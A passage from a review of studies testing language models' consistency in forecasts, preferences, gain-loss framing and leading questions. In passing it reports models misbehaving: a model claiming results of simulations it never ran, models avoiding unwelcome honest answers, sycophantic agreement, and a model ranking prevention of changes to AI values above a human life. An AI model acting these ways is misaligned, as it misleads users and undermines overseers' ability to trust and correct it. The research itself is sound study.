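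The failure rates for the two rules are not directly comparable. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy before applying the same threshold of 0.2, so any discrepancy above 0.04 counted as a failure. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its failure rate fell to 3% on negation but rose to 69% on Bayes' rule. That rise is five of 51 sets of questions and could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement on negation carried over to Bayes' rule.

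The same researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether defendants should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, its decision switched from denying bail to granting it after they made the defendant's criminal record worse.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules and eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training cutoffs, and their outcomes were known by the time of the study, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. GPT-4o combined the questions into logically related sets, and a further check removed sets without the intended relation. Each model then answered every question separately.

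To measure a violation, they calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market offering the model's probabilities as prices. If the model gives p for an event and q for its negation, then

violation = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The ticket buyer's probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 give a violation of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the limit for passing any of the ten rules. The measure is stricter when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.10 away from 1, but their violation is about 0.057. This suits medical questions, since a patient would usually care more about the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk of death than between a 50% and a 60% chance of full recovery.

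OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, broke the negation rule in 58% of the sets from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles. It broke the conditional probability rule in 41% of the forecasting-site sets and 66% of the news sets.

### Consistency and accuracy

Models with smaller violations tended to forecast better. Across all ten rules, the correlation between the violation measure and the Brier score was 0.62 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for the news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so consistency was a slightly better guide to forecasting skill than MMLU. Violations of some rules tracked the Brier score much more closely than others. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for conditional probability, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for negation.

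One likely reason is that a model can satisfy some of the rules without knowing anything. A program that answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten. It would fail the conditional probability rule, for example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The three rules it would fail were the ones that correlated best with accuracy on the news questions.

Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them fit together. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Training a model to pass a few such checks might therefore not make its forecasts more accurate.

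Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided a stock's possible return on the next day into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of ranges. A program then found the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This profit equals the smallest amount by which every probability must be allowed to move, up or down, to make the whole set coherent. For the ticket buyer it is 0.05, because lowering each price by five points removes the contradiction.

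The average ranged from 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2. The models ranked in nearly the same order by coherence as by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This correlation is less decisive than it looks, because the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216 and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy. Incoherence also worsens the Brier score directly, as it did for the ticket buyer, which probably explains part of the gap for the least coherent models.

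None of these tests can catch a model that is consistently wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but perfectly coherent.

### One conversation or several

Run-to-run variation explained little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time. But asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence.

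Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with questions about politics, technology and other world events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a new chat, the models broke most of the rules in more than half of the sets. Within a single conversation, Gemini failed on 10% of the sets and Gemma on one of the 30. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting store of beliefs across chats.

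If the patient asks about success and failure in the same chat, the figures will therefore probably add up to 100%. This tells her little, because the model can subtract its earlier answer from 100. Asking the second question in a new chat is a harder test.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models could revise probabilities correctly as evidence came in. They invented types of protein and told each model how likely every experimental result was for each type. The models' revised probabilities were far from correct without reasoning, but recent open models came close to the exact answers when they used it. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results from simulations it had not run. Its answers were nearly right once it could run Python code. The models were given every probability they needed for these problems,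 which is rarely the case when a patient asks a question.

### Preferences that fit together

Preferences can conflict with each other even though there are no true values to compare them with. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. If they are transitive, an agent that prefers surgery to physiotherapy, and physiotherapy to waiting, also prefers surgery to waiting. When preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, we can give each option a number, called its utility, so that the preferred option always has the higher number. The agent then chooses as if it were maximising utility.

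No set of numbers can represent a circular ranking, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. That person would pay a little for each swap to an option they prefer, and after three swaps they would have their original option and less money.

Economists also test for utility maximisation by changing prices. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes in each of two rounds.

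| Round | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Basket chosen | Cost of the other round's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes | 80 |

In each round, the shopper could have bought the other basket and had 20 points left over. The choices therefore imply that the shopper prefers each basket to the other. The usual rationality score is the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before such contradictions disappear, which is 0.8 here. A score of 1 means the choices contain no contradictions.

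*The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo made choices like these about food, risky investments, payments now or later, and sharing money with a stranger. It scored higher than a sample of 347 Americans in all four areas. Its score fell substantially, and much more than people's, when the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or offered 11 fixed options instead of a free choice. A high score doesn't require weighing the options, since a program that always spent half its points on each good would score 1.

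In *STEER*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) tested a much broader idea of economic rationality. They listed 64 elements, from arithmetic and transitivity to strategy in games, and wrote multiple-choice questions for 49 of them at up to 13 levels of difficulty. Of the 14 models tested, those with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with excellent results up to level 5, but it was no better than guessing from level 9 up. It had generated the questions, which may have helped it. Most of STEER tests whether a model picks the right answer to a decision problem, so a good result does not show that the model's own preferences are consistent.

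### Rankings of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or saving a child from a terminal illness. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to reply only "A" or "B". From the replies they estimated an average utility μ and a spread σ for each outcome, using the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

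Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. When the averages are equal, the probability is 50%.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The largest models ranked fewer than 1% of random groups of three outcomes in a circle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

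Later studies have replicated the finding of coherent choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. Circular rankings were again rarer in more capable models.

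A model's preference can be coherent and still be bad for the user. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Their pooled estimate implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A patient with a poor prognosis, for example, has good reason to worry about this tendency.

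### Whether forced choices reveal preferences or create them

A model that must reply "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that on close comparisons GPT-4o often picked A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked B. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked A counted as indifferent. They argue that models forced to choose express indifference by picking the same letter in both orders. That may be right, but a user who asks only once gets an apparently firm choice that depends on the order of the options. Wang and colleagues also found large position biases in several models and removed them statistically before ranking the tasks.

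A model's preferences can also change with the task it is given. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes with no stated purpose, and again while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order was similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when writing the school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when no purpose was stated.

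Exchange rates were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Any two settings typically differed by less, a factor of about 1.55. Even so, GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate for American and Japanese lives should not be read as a fixed property of the model. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model's preferences change with the setting or the model is predicting what the reader of an essay or a Reddit post expects.

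Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's rankings of outcomes affect anything besides its choices. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because judges preferred the work they did when urged to try hard 77% of the time. The models also did worse work when the prize would fund something harmful, so they were not simply ignoring the promised outcome.

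A model's answers to forced choices are therefore stable in some respects, and its broad ranking of outcomes stays the same when the setting changes. The finer rankings depend partly on the task, and a high rank does not show that the model will work harder for that outcome. If the patient asks the model to choose between surgery and waiting, she should also ask with the options reversed and with "it depends on what matters to you" as a permitted answer.

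## Testing whether gain and loss wording changes a choice

A test of gain-loss framing keeps the options fixed and changes how they are described, so that one version states what people keep and the other states what they lose. When the patient reverses the order of surgery and waiting, by contrast, she still describes each in the same words. Psychologists devised the framing test to study people, and researchers who test language models still borrow from a problem published in 1981.

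### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
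|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Loss | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups had the same sure programme and the same gamble. Each programme saves 200 people on average, and a person can rationally prefer either. But the preference depended on the description, which violates a rule that decision theorists call description invariance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people in them would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

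Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that hundreds of later papers have found the effect, and that changing the task alters its size but does not eliminate it.

The patient's question is an example of what psychologists call attribute framing, because "90 of 100 operations succeed" and "10 of 100 fail" describe one feature of one option. The disease problem is a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, so it falls under risky-choice framing. Researchers usually explain attribute framing by the pleasant or unpleasant associations of words such as "succeed" and "fail". Their explanation for the disease problem is more elaborate.

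### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, as part of prospect theory, that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and that each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. For example, the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of saving x people is the square root of x. Then the sure programme beats the gamble:

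value of saving 200 = √200 = 14.1

value of a 1/3 chance of saving 600 = 1/3 × √600 = 8.2

If the reference point is instead that nobody dies, each death is a loss, and the same curve favours the gamble:

value of losing 400 = −√400 = −20

value of a 2/3 chance of losing 600 = −2/3 × √600 = −16.3

The theory also says that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. This would multiply both loss figures by the same number, so it doesn't change which option looks better. The theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is lower than the probability itself when that probability is moderate or high. This makes the gamble less attractive when the outcomes are described as lives saved and less frightening when they are described as deaths, so it strengthens both preferences.

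Prospect theory also covers cases in which the outcomes themselves change. When Tversky and Kahneman offered a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, 84% of people took the sure gain. When they offered a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000, 87% took the gamble. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* calls this pattern with real gains and losses the "reflection effect". The effect does not break description invariance, because winning money and losing it are different outcomes.

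Gain and loss wording can lead people to make choices that cost them money. The 73% of people who took both the sure gain and the risky loss ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Taking the risky gain and the sure loss would have left them $10 better off in either case.

### Adapting the test to language models

A model can answer both versions of a problem, provided that each goes into a new conversation. The usual measure is

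framing gap = % choosing the sure option under gain wording − % choosing it under loss wording

Among the students tested in 1981, the gap between the two wordings was 50 percentage points. To measure this gap reliably in a model, each topic has to appear in both a gain and a loss wording that describe the same outcomes. If an outbreak appeared only in terms of lives saved and a wildfire only in terms of land lost, the topic could cause the difference in answers, rather than the wording. The order of the options should also vary at random, to cancel out any position bias.

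Repeating each prompt shows how much of the gap between the gain and loss wordings could be noise. If a model picks the sure option half the time, 30 runs per wording give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points on the gap, and 120 runs per wording reduce it to about 13.

The scenarios should also be new, since the disease problem and its usual answers are probably in every model's training text. This weakens some early evidence, such as the framing effect Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported for GPT-3 in 2023, which they found using classic problems.

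### Choices between equally good options

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) took most of these precautions in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios, each with 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always saved a third of the units, and the gamble saved all or none. In two scenarios, the gamble had a 1-in-3 chance of success. In the other two, the chance was unknown but "plausibly between 10% and 50%".

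Every topic appeared in both wordings, with the options in random order and 30 runs per version. All six models answered without a reasoning stage. In some runs, a model could choose up to two, three or four of seven information cards before answering, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case". The table gives the main results, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model | Safe option, gain wording, no cards | Safe option, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to 2 cards | Gap, up to 4 cards |
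|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models followed the human pattern, and four had a larger gap than the students tested in 1981. With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them. Only two of the 18 were clearly below 10 points, the threshold Chandramouli and Gernand had set in advance for a gap too small to matter much.

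The smaller gaps do not prove that information makes a model less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, for example by adding delays or side effects. The models already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so the cards could raise the rate of safe choices only under loss wording. That would narrow the gap even if the models were still just as sensitive to wording. The prompt also changed from one turn to two when cards became available. Between the two-card and four-card limits, where the format stayed the same, the gap shrank in four models and grew in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini.

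With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 73% of the time when the outbreak was described by its deaths, and at least 96.7% of the time in every other case. Without the outbreak scenario, its gap was at most one point. The outbreak is the scenario most like the disease problem, so the model may have been repeating a familiar text or reacting to the explicit mention of deaths.

Wording within a frame also affected the gap. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the original scenarios but kept the frame, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A framing gap measured on one problem in one wording is therefore a poor guide to a model's general behaviour.

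### Lotteries in which winning becomes losing

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared how 20 models chose between lotteries. The models included several training stages of the same open models. The three pairs of lotteries were similar to classic problems but not copied from them.

| First lottery | Second lottery | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
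| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

The model could win these amounts in the gain version and lose them in the loss version. Ge and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and repeated every prompt ten times. They compared the model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the best average payoff.

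The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the payoff-maximising agent. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational. They report that option order and the switch between gains and losses strongly affected the conversational models but barely affected the reasoning models. They trace this difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

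This is good evidence that the reasoning models calculate payoffs reliably. It is much weaker evidence about framing, because losing 3,500 is not another description of winning 3,500. The loss version changes the outcomes, as in Tversky and Kahneman's money problem. If p is the share of runs in which a model picks a given lottery, the score for consistency between frames is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

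A model gets full marks if it always switches lotteries when gains become losses, as the payoff-maximising agent does. In the second pair, that agent gambles for the 5,000 and accepts the sure loss of 3,500. But someone who takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, also gets full marks on that pair. A cautious person who takes the certain amount both times scores zero, although disliking risk in both cases is coherent.

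Ge and colleagues were surprised that the 360 people given the same choices seemed less affected by the frame than the conversational models. This may be partly because people who reverse their attitude to risk, the usual human pattern, count as consistent on this measure.

A habit of picking the first option could also look like a framing effect. A model with that habit would choose the same lottery in the gain and loss versions whenever the options were in the same order, so it would score zero for framing if the researchers compared the versions order by order. Order strongly affected the conversational models, so some of their apparent sensitivity to framing may come from order effects.

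### Advice with an "uncertain" option

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested questions much closer to the patient's. They kept 240 of 288 scenarios written by GPT-5, divided equally between health, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, the user is considering a treatment a doctor recommended for a chronic condition. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the treatment will lead to a positive health outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both end by asking what the user should do.

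Each scenario appeared in gain, loss and neutral versions, with success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that each pair described the same decision. The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk and their own confidence from 1 to 5, and give a brief explanation.

Zhang and colleagues got valid answers to all three versions for 6,644 combinations of model, scenario and probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of them (32.4%). It switched between yes and no in only 42, or 0.63% of all combinations. The other 98.1% of changes were to or from "uncertain".

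| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, raises the overall figure. The other six models average about 27%, which is still more than a quarter of the comparisons.

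Mentioning failure made the advice more cautious. In 1,301 cases, the answer changed from uncertain under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it changed from "yes" to uncertain. Together these make up 92% of all changes. The models also rated the same action as riskier under loss wording, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%.

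The explanations changed along with the labels. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses on a five-point scale without seeing which wording had produced each response. On average, they rated the responses to loss wording 0.27 points higher for how risky they made the action seem and 0.32 points higher for how firmly they steered the user towards a course of action.

To compare these changes with ordinary variation between runs, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons and answers to opposite wordings in 34.3%, so chance alone cannot account for the effect.

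### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro looks steady in one study and not in the other

Gain-loss framing barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro and other reasoning models in the lotteries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. Both results can be true because the tasks differ in what the model can calculate, how it may answer and what the wording changes.

In each lottery question, one option has the best average payoff, which takes two multiplications to find. If the model calculates this, it has a reason for its choice that the wording can't easily override. The treatment question doesn't allow such a calculation, because the prompt gives a 60% chance of a good outcome but not how good the outcome would be, what happens otherwise or what the side effects are. The model has to fill these gaps with assumptions, which a mention of failure can influence.

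Another result from Ge and colleagues fits this explanation. They also showed the models a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each lottery instead of its probabilities, so the models had to estimate the averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices then moved noticeably further from the best payoff than those of GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-R1 did, and the choices of most of the open reasoning models moved a long way.

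The number of recommendations that change also depends on which answers the model can give. Suppose a model's support for an action runs from 0 to 1, and the model answers yes above 0.6, no below 0.4 and "uncertain" in between. If loss wording lowers its support by 0.16, cases between 0.6 and 0.76 change from yes to uncertain, and cases between 0.4 and 0.56 change from uncertain to no. If cases are spread evenly over the scale, 32% of the recommendations change, but none changes from yes to no. If the model had to choose yes or no, with the boundary at 0.5, the same shift would change only 16%.

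This example is invented, but it shows how a modest change of attitude can produce figures like those of Zhang and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendation switched directly between yes and no in only about two of roughly 950 comparisons. By that stricter measure, the model looks steady in the advice task too.

The changes involving "uncertain" still matter to the patient, because an answer of "no" may persuade her to cancel the operation, whereas "uncertain" leaves her decision open. Gemini's rating of its own confidence also differed between the two wordings, by an average of 1.57 points on the five-point scale, more than twice the difference for any other model.

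On the 32 conversational scenarios, Gemini changed its recommendation in 14.1% of comparisons. This set was smaller and used different prompts, so the lower rate may reflect either the conversational style or the particular scenarios. In either case, a single percentage is a poor summary of how the model responds to framing.

### A vote in which the wording changes the rules

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) covers the most models of these studies and is the hardest to interpret. Wang and Zhang gave each of 82 models two versions of a voting problem, 20 times per version. In both versions, people vote for A or B, and those who choose B may die if too few others also choose B.

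The first version begins with the rule that anyone who chooses A will survive, then adds that those who choose B will die if less than 50% choose B. The second version says that if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if more than 50% choose B, everyone will survive. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. The rate rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models and from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's.

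Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent and give a table of outcomes as proof, but the table includes rules that the prompts leave out. The second version does not state that people who choose A will survive if A wins, which is the most important fact in the first version. The first version does not explicitly state that everyone survives if B wins. For an exact tie, the first version implies that those who chose B survive, while the second has no rule. A model could therefore read the two versions as different problems without making a mistake.

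Even if we supply the missing rules, the best vote still depends on what other people will do. If everyone reads a text that emphasises the survival of all, more of them may choose B, which makes B safer. Changing a vote with the wording could then be a sensible response to how others are likely to vote. Another difficulty is that the options stayed in the same order throughout.

The study is good evidence that changing the text can greatly change a model's choice, but the 64.5-point difference should not count as a measure of irrational framing. The study's comparison of trials with and without visible reasoning also should not count as a measure of how much reasoning helps, because the trials were not matched pairs from the same models. Between the versions, the share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% in trials with visible reasoning and from 5.4% to 81.1% in the others.

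### Whether "200 saved" means the same as "400 die"

Some psychologists also dispute that the two versions of the original disease problem are equivalent. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that "200 people will be saved" gives no information about the other 400. A reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, just as "400 people will die" may mean that at least 400 will die. Saving at least 200 is better than losing at least 400, so someone who reads the numbers this way has a good reason to prefer the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

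Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone and asked participants how they had read the number. It meant "at least" to 64% of them and "exactly" to 30%. The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". When the sure option said that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, most participants read the numbers as exact. When both options were fully spelled out, the frame had no effect on choices.

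Other researchers have challenged these findings. In another experiment, Mandel had added the word "exactly" to the sure option, and the framing gap fell from 32 points to 16. With about 38 people per group, that drop could have been due to chance. In *Exactly* (2013), the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, writing as Joe and Leif, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect with the word "exactly". They also report that in a colleague's classes, 63% of students chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die.

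The newest reply is *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026). An earlier experiment by DeKay and a colleague had found an effect even when both options were fully described, but that comparison involved only 97 people. DeKay repeated it with 1,697 participants across all conditions, put the options in random order and assigned extra people to the complete descriptions. The effect persisted. Mandel is right that incomplete descriptions matter, because they change the size of the effect and can even reverse it, but they do not explain all of it.

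A separate objection is that a speaker's choice of words carries information even when the numbers are exact. A surgeon who says that 90 of 100 operations succeed probably thinks better of the operation than one who says that 10 of 100 fail. A patient who responds to the difference may be using that information sensibly. *A Blind Spot in Research on Foreign Language Effects* cites the view that we cannot judge framing effects without considering pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* argues that breaking a rational norm in a laboratory does not show that someone will decide badly in ordinary life.

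This objection applies to chatbots too. If the patient writes that her operation has a 10% chance of failing, she may be worried, and the model can reasonably spend more time on the risks. A different recommendation is harder to justify, because she may have copied the figure from a leaflet, and then the wording reflects the leaflet's author and not her own concerns. Kühberger thinks framing effects show that human judgement is adaptive more than that it is irrational, but also accepts that different preferences are harder to defend when one description gives a 70% chance of success and the other a 30% chance of failure.

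### Which tests survive the objections

The model studies differ in how far these two objections apply to them.

| Test | What differs between the versions | Could a number mean "at least"? | Could the wording be a hint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandramouli and Gernand, no cards | Units saved or units lost | Yes | Yes |
| Chandramouli and Gernand, up to four cards | The same, but the cards usually supply both numbers | Mostly no | Partly |
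| Zhang and colleagues | Chance of success or chance of failure | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and Zhang | Which voting rules the prompt states | Not the main problem, since rules are missing | Yes |
| Ge and colleagues | Winning money or losing it | Irrelevant, since the outcomes differ | Irrelevant, since the outcomes differ |

Ge and colleagues avoid both objections only because their two versions are not meant to have the same outcomes. Zhang and colleagues' versions are equivalent if a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure are exact figures, but if each means "at least", the success version describes better odds. Most of the changes disappeared when their prompt stated both probabilities, but this does not show which objection is right, because stating both removes the ambiguity and the hint together.

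The four-card condition gives the best evidence that incomplete descriptions don't fully explain the framing effect in models. For the outbreak, the "Benefits" card gives the number of people the safe option is guaranteed to save (200), and the "Worst case" card gives the number not saved (400). At the four-card limit, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick opened each of these cards in at least 84% of runs. They usually had both numbers, but their framing gaps were still 66 and 32 points. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the gaps were 4 and 6 points, so missing information may explain much more of their original reaction to the wording.

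A stricter test would give both numbers and all the payoffs in each version, and tell the model that a program had picked the wording at random. None of these studies did all of this. Chandramouli and Gernand also left out reasoning models, partly because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to framing. That finding is a weak reason to assume that reasoning models would pass the disease problem with new facts, because the lotteries changed the outcomes as well as the description.

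The closest result for a more recent model comes from Smolin and Wilder, who found that GPT-5.6 Terra largely kept to one threshold for acting, however they presented the costs. That is encouraging for decisions with stated costs. But the patient doesn't say how much she minds pain or a long recovery, so her question is more like the advice scenarios, where GPT-5 changed its recommendation in a third of the comparisons.

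## Testing leading questions and irrelevant details

A prompt can also steer a model without describing anything as a gain or a loss. Suppose the patient has given the model her full medical history. She could name an answer in her question, asking "Is surgery the right choice?" instead of "Which treatment is right?" She could stress one part of her history by asking "Given that the pain keeps me awake, which treatment is right?" Or she could mention what she paid for parking at the hospital. None of these should change the advice, because her history already included the trouble sleeping and parking has no bearing on her treatment. If her history had not mentioned that the pain keeps her awake, a different answer could be reasonable, so a fair test has to stress only facts the model already has.

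### Leading questions and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards a user's opinion or give in to pressure. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) define it by whether the model would have answered differently if the content had been the same but the user had taken the other side. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on moral disputes, debate questions and choices between two written answers. The models mostly moved towards the user's side, and usually moved further when the user sounded more certain.

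A question can be leading without expressing an opinion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared questions such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" with statements of the same claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in response to the questions and much more in response to the statements. The study scored traits such as flattery and excessive agreement on topics with no clear answer, so it does not show whether a leading question changes a factual answer.

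A tag question, such as "Surgery is better, right?", names an answer and hints that the user believes it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested tags on 106 models, using 20 everyday choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. On average, the models said yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% to "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Adding "right?" tended to raise agreement in older models and lower it in newer ones. It raised agreement by 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

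A user's wishes can still sway the newer models. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the plain question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. The effect of "right?" also depended on the plain question Parikh compared it with. It averaged −7 points with the wording above, −1 when the question listed both names and −17 when the question was "Should I go with Luna?"

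### FramingQA

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested leading questions on subjects where a wrong answer can have serious consequences. Its 756 cases cover law (294), finance (200), medicine (100) and household tasks for a simulated robot (162). Specialists set the right answer for each case and chose plausible wrong ones. A language model then drafted differently worded questions, which the specialists accepted or rejected. The benchmark has 54,756 questions.

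In one legal test case, someone wants to bring a small-claims action against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks whom to file it against. The model has to classify the problem as "courts" rather than a wrong category such as "consumer".

| Category named | Question | Expected answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Is this a courts question?" | Yes | Yes |
| Right, negated | "This is not a courts question, correct?" | No | Yes |
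| Wrong | "Is this a consumer question?" | No | Yes |
| Wrong, negated | "This is not a consumer question, correct?" | Yes | Yes |

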